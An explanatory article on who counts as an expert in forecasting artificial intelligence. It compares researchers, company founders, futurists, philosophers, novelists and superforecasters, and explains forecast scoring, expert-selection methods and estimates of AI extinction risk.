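# Who counts as an AI expert: entrepreneurs, futurists, philosophers and novelists as sources of forecasts about artificial intelligence

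## Who makes forecasts about AI, and why is their expertise disputed?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of what computer systems will be able to do, when, and how this will affect people. Many of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though the exact wording of the definition varies between studies. The people who make AI forecasts include university AI researchers, founders of AI companies, professional futurists, philosophers, science-fiction writers and people who do well in forecasting tournaments.

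No profession trains people to forecast AI. A forecast may require three separate skills: building AI systems, putting sound probabilities on uncertain events, and understanding how employers, governments and the public respond to a new technology. Someone who claims that AI will do most office work by 2035, for example, must judge how fast the software will improve and how quickly firms will reorganise around it, without being surer of either than the evidence allows. A gifted engineer may be good at judging only the software.

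Grace and colleagues (2024), who surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, acknowledged that their respondents' expertise was in AI and that they knew of no unusual forecasting skill among them. They also cited earlier research in which specialists forecast poorly. But they considered AI researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because researchers know the technology and have watched it advance. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, was more critical in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*. It said that a researcher can publish papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm and still be a poor judge of trends across the whole field.

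Even a researcher with a talent for forecasting would still have no track record of predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence, because it has never happened before. A track record is a forecaster's past predictions, including the misses, scored against what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the lack of one as the most important weakness of expert surveys.

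### Timing, effects and danger

People disagree about who counts as an AI expert partly because they treat all forecasts about AI as the same kind of statement. Some forecasts are about when a capability will arrive, some about how it will affect work and society, and some about how dangerous it will be. Knowledge that helps with one kind may be of little use for another.

A timeline forecast gives a date, or probabilities by date, for the arrival of a given capability. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than people. To judge such a forecast, it helps to know how present systems work, where they fail and how quickly computing power is growing. AI researchers know much of this, but they have less claim to expertise on how much investors will spend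 on the next generation of machines, which also affects the date.

Claims about AI's effects on work and society concern what happens once a capability exists. Those effects depend on wages, regulation, habit and the cost of changing how an organisation runs, which are matters for economists and historians of technology at least as much as for programmers. Many AI specialists make such claims anyway. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century".

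In the 2023 survey, forecasts of AI's capabilities differed widely from forecasts of its effects. The same researchers gave much later dates for the automation of all occupations than for the automation of all tasks, with only a 20% chance of the former by 2079. 80,000 Hours finds this puzzling, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and offers two explanations. Respondents may have pictured a world in which people still want humans in certain jobs, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought the questions through. If they were picturing human priests, they were forecasting what people will want from one another, and a career in machine learning gives nobody special authority on that. If they had not thought the questions through, much of the gap came from the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* classes differences of this kind as effects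 of wording.

Forecasts of danger estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They depend on whether developers can control what they build, what criminals or armies might do with it, and how rival states behave when each fears falling behind. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates. Perhaps thinking about the risks reveals the danger, or perhaps people who already worry about AI spend more time thinking about it. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

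An economist who has no idea when AGI will arrive may still have something useful to say about how it would affect wages, and being very good at predicting next year's hardware may not make a chip designer any better than a newspaper reader at judging the risk of war.

### The groups, and how far they overlap

Academic researchers are the usual domain experts, people with specialist knowledge of the subject of the forecast. Among the best known is Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who helped develop neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and underlie present-day AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Company founders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind see the next generation of systems before anyone outside does, as 80,000 Hours observes, but they also have products to promote and money to raise.

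Futurists specialize in long-range prediction, and the one most associated with AI is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Among philosophers, Nick Bostrom has written at length about machines more intelligent than people. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) says that philosophers contribute by examining what intelligence is and what follows if it exceeds anything evolution has produced. Avin rates the arguments in books by specialists of all kinds, including AI researchers, as generally high in quality, but says that their predictions tend to fare poorly. The reasons given include partial perspectives, nonlinear trends and few chances to check probabilities against results. Novelists such as Vernor Vinge and Arthur C. Clarke have even fewer such chances, because critics and readers do not judge a novel mainly by whether its future came about.

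Superforecasters have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, usually on near-term political and economic questions. Eli Lifland is a leader of Samotsvety, a team that 80,000 Hours counts among the most successful superforecasters. But their skill may not carry over to an event that is decades away and unlike anything before it. Many superforecasters also know little about AI, and those who know more, including Samotsvety's members, tend to have come to the subject because they already thought it important.

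Everyone outside the first group is roughly a non-academic forecaster, meaning someone whose public standing on AI does not rest on university research in AI. Many people fit this definition only partly. A philosopher may hold a university chair and never have trained a neural network. Hinton spent years at Google as well as in Toronto. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, is both a professor at University College London and the chief executive of an AI start-up. Lifland also worked on the AI 2027 project's forecast of when AI would surpass human programmers, so he is by now something of a specialist.

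Vinge is the clearest case of a novelist whom the label misdescribes. He took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971 and began teaching mathematics at San Diego State University the following year. According to the New York Times obituary, reprinted as Artdaily's *Vernor Vinge innovative science fiction novelist dies at 79*, he moved to computer science after he began playing with real computers, and he retired in 2000 to write. San Diego State University's *Emeritius* lists him as a professor emeritus of computer science for 1972 to 2000. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that machines would overtake human intelligence. He wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA and signed it from a university department of mathematical sciences. The futurist Kurzweil's website now reprints it under the heading *What is the Singularity?*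 (1993) and describes it as an academic paper. A survey that sorted people by occupation could therefore put Vinge in any of several categories. None of this makes him an AI researcher, and the courses mentioned in the obituary were on networks and operating systems, which are neighbouring subjects.

Clarke had scientific training, but he earned his degree after publishing the paper that made his name as a prophet. He joined the Royal Air Force in 1941 and worked on radar that guided aircraft in to land. In October 1945 the British radio magazine *Wireless World* printed his proposal for relaying broadcasts by satellite. He had submitted the text to the air force censor that July, according to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications*. He graduated from King's College London in 1948 with first-class honours in physics and mathematics, according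 to Mark's *Sir Arthur Charles Clarke*, a memorial tribute for the US National Academy of Engineering, which had elected him a foreign associate in 1986. When he wrote the satellite paper, he had practical knowledge of radio and a long-standing enthusiasm for rockets. This was real expertise even without a degree, but expertise in radio and space does not automatically extend to thinking machines.

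Hassabis is both a researcher and a founder. He studied computer science at Cambridge, started a video-game company, earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London in 2009 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). A reader can fairly take any date he gives for AGI as both the judgment of a leading scientist and a statement from someone with a large stake in the answer.

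Surveys of "experts" have the same problem. Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran an early one in the 2010s, available as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Of the 170 people who stated their main discipline, 107 named computer science and 20 named philosophy. Respondents also rated their own expertise from 0 to 9, giving themselves an average of 6.26 for technical work in AI and 5.85 for the questions they had just answered about its future. The gap is small, but it is consistent with the view that building AI and forecasting it are different skills. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), another survey, counted AI researchers, professional forecasters and philosophers as experts. Two participants remarked that the results would depend on who within each group chose to take part.

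### How to score a forecast

People can choose between forecasters by their credentials or by the accuracy of their past forecasts. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the American weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecaster gives each event a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, so a lower score is better.

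Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to some event, another gives 0.6, and the event happens.

- The forecaster who said 0.1 scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.
- The forecaster who said 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36, and the cautious forecaster would have come out ahead. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time, so a long-run average above 0.25 is worse than giving that answer to every question. The squaring also removes any reward for exaggerating confidence. A person who believes the chance is 0.6 can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so. If the same person claimed certainty, they could expect to score 0 six times in ten and 1 the other four, for an average of 0.40.

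A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration is useful but limited. If three in ten of the questions in a tournament turn out "yes", a contestant who answers 0.3 to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely. That contestant's Brier score is 0.21, and a rival who can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones will do better.

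The most common way to combine many people's forecasts, a step called aggregation, is to take the median, which is the middle answer when all of them are listed in order. If five people expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2200, the median is 2035, while the ordinary average is about 2069 because the one distant guess moves it about three decades later. Such outliers have little effect on the median, so the median doesn't show how extreme they are. In the survey behind the 2047 figure, some researchers expected high-level machine intelligence within a few years and others thought it would take centuries.

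A single right or wrong forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The forecaster who said 0.1 in the example may not have made a mistake, since one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives that probability does happen. Forecasters can also be right by luck. If a hundred people each name a different year of this century for the arrival of AGI, and it arrives within the century, one of them will have named the correct year, regardless of what they knew.

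The same problem arises with a real question. LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. If the answer is "yes", a forecast of 81% scores about 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it is "no", the 81% forecast scores about 0.66 and the 30% forecast scores 0.09. A "yes" would therefore make the optimists look like much better forecasters. But some of them may give high numbers to every question about AI progress, which would worsen their scores wherever progress is slow, and only a long list of questions would reveal this habit. The questions also need to be reasonably independent of one another, because one surprising advance can make many optimistic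 forecasts come true together.

The public does not keep lists of forecasters' successes and failures. The orbit that Clarke proposed for satellites is now named after him. In 1947 he also predicted nuclear-powered rockets within 20 years, but Mark could no longer find that article when he wrote his tribute.

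## What would make someone an expert on the future of AI?

Without scored records of past forecasts, people judge forecasters by other signs, such as a university post, a successful company or a famous book. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have developed more careful tests of expertise, but few had AI in mind, and the same person would not rank highest on every test.

In *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how lay people should choose between specialists who disagree, Goldman (2001) distinguished being an expert from being reputed to be one. In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. Someone who knows all the evidence but is mostly wrong about the main questions is an expert only in a weaker sense. Many people are experts in this weaker sense on when AGI will arrive, but nobody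 can show that they are an expert in the strong sense, because nobody yet knows the date.

Suppose four people each predict that AGI will arrive within ten years. One is a professor of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. Another founded a company that sells AI systems. The third is a philosopher who has written about machine intelligence for years, and the fourth is a novelist best known for a book about a thinking computer.

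### Credentials and the respect of colleagues

All four have credentials. The professor has a doctorate, a list of publications and the respect of other researchers. Investors have backed the founder, who may or may not have scientific training. The philosopher's standing comes from other philosophers, and the novelist's from critics and readers. None of the people who gave them this standing were judging their skill at forecasting. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among experts, in which established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered its methods and accepted facts. The professor's doctorate is good evidence that she has learned the methods of machine learning, but no doctorate can certify that someone knows how to predict when AGI will arrive, because there are no accepted methods for doing so.

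Even within a field, respect may be a poor guide to accuracy. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in subjects such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants briefly described their careers to one another, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well each person, themselves included, would do in a test. The test had five to ten factual questions, and the organisers took the answers from unpublished results and official databases. Participants answered alone, saw and discussed the group's answers, and then answered again.

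Workshop participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. People with more years of experience received higher ratings. But the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative figure means that higher-rated people tended to make smaller errors. None of the correlations with error was statistically significant.

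Status may still have some value as a guide to accuracy. After the discussion, five of the six correlations were negative, though one was almost zero. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and one workshop of that size produced −0.441. Larger groups might have revealed a modest advantage for respected people. But even the strongest correlation, −0.47, would mean that status explained only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. The average of a group's answers after discussion generally did at least as well as its most respected member. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people was to test them.

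Everyone in those workshops had relevant training, so the study compared respected specialists with less respected ones, not with novelists. Burgman and colleagues accept that specialists usually beat lay people on facts within their own subject. The professor's academic post is therefore a fair reason to trust her over the novelist on how neural networks behave, but a much weaker reason to trust her over a little-known colleague.

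Credentials also cannot settle a dispute between two people who both have them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently without being able to do it. People usually acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with those who can do the work.

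The professor has contributory expertise in at least her part of machine learning. A founder who still designs and trains systems has it too. One who mainly raises money and hires people probably has interactional expertise in the engineering and contributory expertise in running a technology company. The latter is useful for judging how much firms will spend on AI. The philosopher may have interactional expertise after years of talking to researchers, and researchers could check by asking a few difficult questions. It is harder to tell whether the novelist has it, because a novelist can use the correct vocabulary and also chooses which questions the characters ask.

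By this test, the professor ranks first as an expert on how to build AI. Forecasting AGI is a different task, and people who can talk to chip engineers, economists and programmers may be better at it than people who can do one of those jobs. This is only a conjecture, because Collins and Evans's distinction is about what people can do and discuss, not whether their predictions come true, and someone who learns to discuss a field can also pick up the mistakes its members share.

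### What an outsider can check

Most people who hear the four forecasts cannot test anyone's command of machine learning. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might still help such a listener choose between rival experts:

- the arguments that each of them gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of their competence, including credentials
- their interests and biases
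- their track records

It is hard for listeners to judge experts by their arguments, because many of the premises are technical claims that listeners cannot check. Goldman thinks a debate can still help indirectly. If a professor answers every point a founder makes, and the founder never answers the professor's points, a listener may reasonably suspect that the professor knows more, even without following the details. But founders and novelists often speak in public for a living, so their quickness and polish may only reflect practice.

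In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) propose a stricter rule for people outside the field, which is to read their forecasts as if the author were unknown. If a novelist's argument seems weaker without the famous name, the name was part of what made it persuasive. They would allow a real expert slightly more leeway, since experience can produce sound judgments that are hard to explain.

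Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose the professor would predict AGI within ten years with probability 0.8 if it will arrive by then, and with probability 0.4 if it won't. Her forecast should double the odds a listener gives to the claim, because 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. A listener who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 2 to 4, or about 33%. If the philosopher is equally reliable and worked independently, the two forecasts multiply the original odds by 4 and bring the listener to 50%.

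Now suppose the philosopher merely repeats whatever the professor says. The second forecast adds nothing, and the listener should stay at 33%. Goldman showed that the same holds for a follower who agrees with the professor only 80% of the time, whether she is right or wrong. The ratio is then (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8), which is still 2. The philosopher's agreement adds evidence only if the philosopher would have been more likely to object had the professor been mistaken. People who write about AI often read the same essays and look at the same graphs, so a hundred similar forecasts may contain far fewer than a hundred separate judgments.

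Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The founder has the most obvious stake of the four, because a forecast of imminent AGI may attract investors. The professor needs grants, and Goldman warns that a whole discipline may exaggerate its findings to win funding, which would be very hard for an outsider to notice. The philosopher and the novelist also gain attention if their subject seems urgent.

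Knowing that a forecaster has a stake in AI is not always enough to tell which way the forecast leans. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25%. Companies do not usually warn that their own products could end civilisation, although such a warning also signals to investors that the products are powerful.

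Goldman thought track records might be a listener's best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. Only a specialist can judge the prediction today, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. People who cannot follow astronomy can thus find out who is good at it. Other philosophers are less hopeful that laypeople can identify experts, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem as Goldman posed it.

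### Measuring expertise directly

Researchers, founders, philosophers and novelists differ in how much of a track record they are likely to have. Researchers publish results much more often than dated predictions. Founders make many dated predictions, but often about their own products, whose release they partly control. Philosophers tend to write about what would follow if machines became intelligent, without saying when. A novelist who sets a story in 2050 has not necessarily predicted anything. Any of them can be scored only on statements that have a date and a clear outcome.

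Checking whether forecasts come true takes years. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke set out a faster method, in which experts answer test questions whose answers the examiner knows and they do not. Those who do well then receive more weight when the group turns to questions that nobody can answer yet. Suppose a professor receives three times the weight of a company founder. If the professor gives an event a probability of 40% and the founder gives it 10%, the combined forecast is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%, compared with a simple average of 25%.

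For AI, an examiner could ask about unpublished test results or last quarter's sales of computer chips. The professor might do best on the test results and the founder on the chips. The philosopher and the novelist would probably do worse on both, but a novelist who scored well would be given weight accordingly. Burgman and colleagues, whose workshops drew on Cooke's procedure, recommend that test questions resemble the ones the experts will have to answer. Such questions are easy to find for forecasts of next year's chip sales, but no questions with known answers resemble the arrival of AGI.

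The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, named after the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, does without correct answers altogether. It rests on the idea that an expert should give different answers to different questions and the same answer when a question comes up again. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency:

index = variance between answers to different questions / variance between repeated answers to the same question

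Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose an examiner asks the professor how many years it will take AI to acquire each of a dozen abilities, and asks again a month later. If her answers to different questions have a variance of 400, and her repeated answers to the same question have a variance of 100, her index is 400 / 100 = 4. In years, the typical spread is about 20 between abilities and about 10 between repeated answers to the same question.

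A dogmatist with a fixed theory of progress might have variances of 900 and 9, which give an index of 100. Such a person, who could be an entrepreneur, futurist, philosopher or novelist, has a definite date for everything and hardly ever changes it, but every date may be wrong.

A low index is more informative than a high one, because the index can rule people out but cannot show that anyone is right. If the founder's date for a robot surgeon changes between two interviews by as much as it differs from his date for a translation program, he has no settled view. Someone who answers "20 years" to every question does not discriminate between them at all, so being consistent does not help.

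### Does the subject allow expertise?

These tests assume there is some skill to find. In 1992 Shanteau compared occupations in which experts judge well, such as weather forecasting and livestock judging, with those in which they judge badly, such as stockbroking, and listed the features of the work that seemed to explain the difference. Armstrong and Sotala applied the list to predictions of when AI will match people. The only clearly favourable feature they found was that people expect such predictions to contain errors.

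Their verdict was about predicting dates far in the future. Conditions for expertise are much better when forecasting how well the best AI system will score on a given benchmark, or standard test, a year ahead.

| Feature that favours good judgment | Benchmark score in one year | AGI within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| The object of judgment stays the same | The test does, the systems do not | No |
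| It concerns things, not behaviour | Mostly | No, it also depends on investors and governments |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | Yes, if the test is public | No, definitions of AGI differ |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Often, from recent scores | Unknown |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes | No |
| Feedback is available | Within a year | After decades |
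| Objective analysis is possible | Yes | For some parts, such as computing power |
| The problem divides into parts | Yes | Yes, but the list of parts may be incomplete |
| Decision aids are common | Trend lines, past scores | Models that nobody has been able to check |

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had studied the errors of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied its successes, reached a similar position in 2009. They agreed that people can develop trustworthy intuitions only if their environment has regular patterns and they get prompt feedback from which to learn them. Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because weather patterns recur and forecasters can check a prediction for tomorrow within a day or so.

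A forecast of benchmark scores one year ahead meets the feedback condition reasonably well and the regularity condition some of the time. Scores often rise along a smooth curve until a new method makes them jump or the best systems reach full marks. The professor and the founder see new results every week, so they have had the chance to learn these patterns. The philosopher and the novelist could learn them too if they wrote down forecasts and checked them.

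Nobody has had the chance to learn from repeated 30-year forecasts of AGI. A person who made one at the age of 30 would learn the result at 60, in time for perhaps one more attempt. It is also unclear how regular progress toward AGI is. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which they cannot. As an example of the second kind, they asked how anyone could estimate when the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since the 19th century, would be solved. Trend lines may be a decent guide to AGI's date if it needs only more computers and more engineering, but if it needs an unknown number of new ideas, a professor's years of experience are little help in predicting when they will come.

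The best-known evidence on long-range expert forecasts comes from politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed forecasts he had collected over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Specialists were barely more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, and often less accurate than simple extrapolations. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while the worse ones tended to explain everything with one big theory. The experts the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the obscure ones, probably because journalists prefer a confident story to one full of caveats.

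Tetlock's experts were political commentators, who become famous in a different way from people who build companies. Still, his results are a reason not to count fame in favour of a founder or a novelist. Fame should hardly matter for a one-year benchmark forecast, because anyone can compare last year's forecasts with the scores. But it can strongly influence whom people believe about the next 30 years, because they have so little else to go on.

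Short forecasts have a weakness too, because a question precise enough to score may no longer be about anything important. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together gave it a 96% chance. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy, since passing an exam does not show that a system can do a job.

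### Is everyone a trespasser?

The date of AGI depends on research, chip manufacturing, investment and politics, so anyone who gives one is using several fields at once. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has a name for what happens when experts pass judgment outside their competence. His main example in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later insisted, against the medical evidence, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. The argument runs as follows:

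1. An expert in a field has enough of its evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence.
2. Some questions need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Ballantyne calls them "hybridized", and one example is what caused the extinction of the dinosaurs.
3. Someone who is an expert in only one of those fields lacks some of the evidence or skills that the question needs.
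4. Forming a confident answer without them is not a reliable or responsible way to reach one.
5. An expert who notices this therefore has a reason to be less confident, unless there is a good reason to think that the gap does no harm in the case at hand.
6. Experts seldom have such a reason.

Ballantyne concludes that experts should usually either learn the other field or give confident answers only to narrower questions. The professor might say how fast error rates have been falling and decline to say when most office workers will lose their jobs. Experts can also speak conditionally. The philosopher, for example, could say what follows if economists are right about some trend.

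The sixth premise is the most open to dispute, and Ballantyne defends it by considering three excuses a trespasser might give. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but it takes some knowledge of a field to dismiss it fairly. The second is that the trespasser already has conclusive evidence, but then it is odd that well-informed people are still arguing. The third, and most tempting, is that skill carries over from one field to another. For example, a founder who has built two successful companies may feel entitled to trust his judgment about another subject.

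Research on learning gives limited support to this excuse. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. In another, specialists in American history were best at interpreting documents about a battle in the American Revolution, but historians of other places and periods still did better than school pupils. Skill seems to transfer to similar problems, and to transfer less as the problems become less similar. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that superior performance in one domain generally transfers very little to others, so skill at escaping checkmate is unrelated to skill at detecting fraud. The professor's judgment may therefore extend to algorithms similar to her own, but not to labour markets or arms races.

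By this standard everyone is a trespasser, because no one has mastered every field that bears on AGI. The charge applies to the professor as well as the novelist, so it doesn't help a listener decide which of them to believe. *Friend or Foe?* (2023) argues that trespassing is virtually inevitable and that interdisciplinary fields depend on it. Noah Smith's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to decide where one field ends and another begins. AI researchers and economists could each call the other trespassers for forecasting automation.

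Ballantyne concedes much of this. He suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions", and recommends doing it with people from the other fields. He argues that trespassers should lower their confidence, but they can still offer opinions. By that standard, a professor or novelist who has consulted an economist and gives a range of 40 years is in a better position than a professor who names a single year. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers can justify themselves more often than most philosophers allow, but only if they know whom to defer to and take the existing debates seriously.

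DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that experts who make judgments outside their field do wrong because they abuse their authority and neglect how vulnerable novices are to it. If that is right, a professor has to be more careful than a novelist. Hardly anyone makes financial plans based on a novel, but many people will assume that a professor of machine learning knows what AI will do to the economy.

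### Can anyone estimate the risk of extinction?

Forecasts of human extinction are the hardest case for every test so far. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such forecasts, whoever makes them. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

A forecaster can support a prediction with similar past events, as a car insurer does with accident records. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but we can't tell from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

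A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones should happen. No comparable theory covers technical progress and government. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers have described catastrophic scenarios in growing detail but still have few methods for giving them probabilities.

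That leaves personal judgment, and estimates based on it differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, superforecasters and domain experts spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to distinguish from zero on the tournament's graph.

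Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot help to choose between them here, though it normally would. Being brilliant at predicting elections does not make someone credible on whether aliens will land next year, and skill at ordinary questions may be just as irrelevant to predicting extinction. They also raise a mathematical problem. Suppose that one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and a second knows it too but never forecasts below 1%, even for events with a true chance of one in a million. If they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average Brier scores will differ by only about 0.0000003. Luck affects the scores so much more than this that, by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

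The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different ones. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 80,000 would be enough. But nobody has scored anything like 80,000 forecasts from one person, and the events being forecast would still be unlike extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict what others may do.

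Some critics reply that it is legitimate to give probabilities to events that happen only once, as Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object to using these particular numbers to justify costly laws.

Governments have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not they state it as a number. Leaving AI development alone is reasonable only if the danger is small enough, and that is also a judgment about an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to support restrictions, they are also too unreliable to support that claim. The burden of proof is a political principle about freedom and is not evidence of how large the danger is.

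Governments can also decide without a precise estimate of the risk by working out how high it would have to be to justify acting. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes this approach, asking how high a risk a planner should tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. Suppose a safety law costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the law would halve the risk. The law is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, because 0.2% × 1,000 × ½ = 1. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert both put the risk higher than that, so they could agree on the law even though their estimates differ. If the law cost 5 units, the threshold would be 1%, and their estimates would fall on opposite sides of it.

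This method still requires someone to guess how well the law would work and how much harm a catastrophe would do. If the estimated harm is great enough, almost any precaution will seem worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The threshold is most useful for cheap measures, which are worth taking across most of the range of estimates. For expensive ones, such as halting AI development, the answer depends on which estimate is right. The professor, the founder, the philosopher and the novelist can offer only reasons for their estimates, because none of them has a relevant track record.

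## How do surveys, official panels and the press decide who is an expert?

Hardly anyone has a record of AI forecasts that have been scored for accuracy, so the organisers of surveys and official panels choose experts by things they can look up, such as publications, citations, job titles and nationality. Journalists seldom publish their criteria for choosing experts and often quote people their readers already know. Any headline about what "AI experts" believe therefore depends on how those experts were chosen.

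### Surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys people who have recently published at a leading AI venue. It had run the survey four times by October 2025, according to its *FAQ*. For the 2022 round, Grace and colleagues invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that authors from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so the exact list of venues probably matters little.

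One paper in the previous year is enough to qualify for the survey, so a doctoral student's answer counts as much as a famous professor's. Senior and junior researchers gave similar estimates of the risk of disaster, so equal weighting made little difference to that result. A bigger worry is that the survey leaves out people such as retired pioneers, economists who study AI but publish outside the venues it covers, and engineers whose employers keep their research secret.

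LEAP defines experts more broadly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they looked for the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. In Goldman's terms, this standard is closer to reputed expertise than to actual expertise. At launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organisers found them through lists of the most-cited authors, top-rated conference papers, contributor credits for leading AI models, and the staff pages of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

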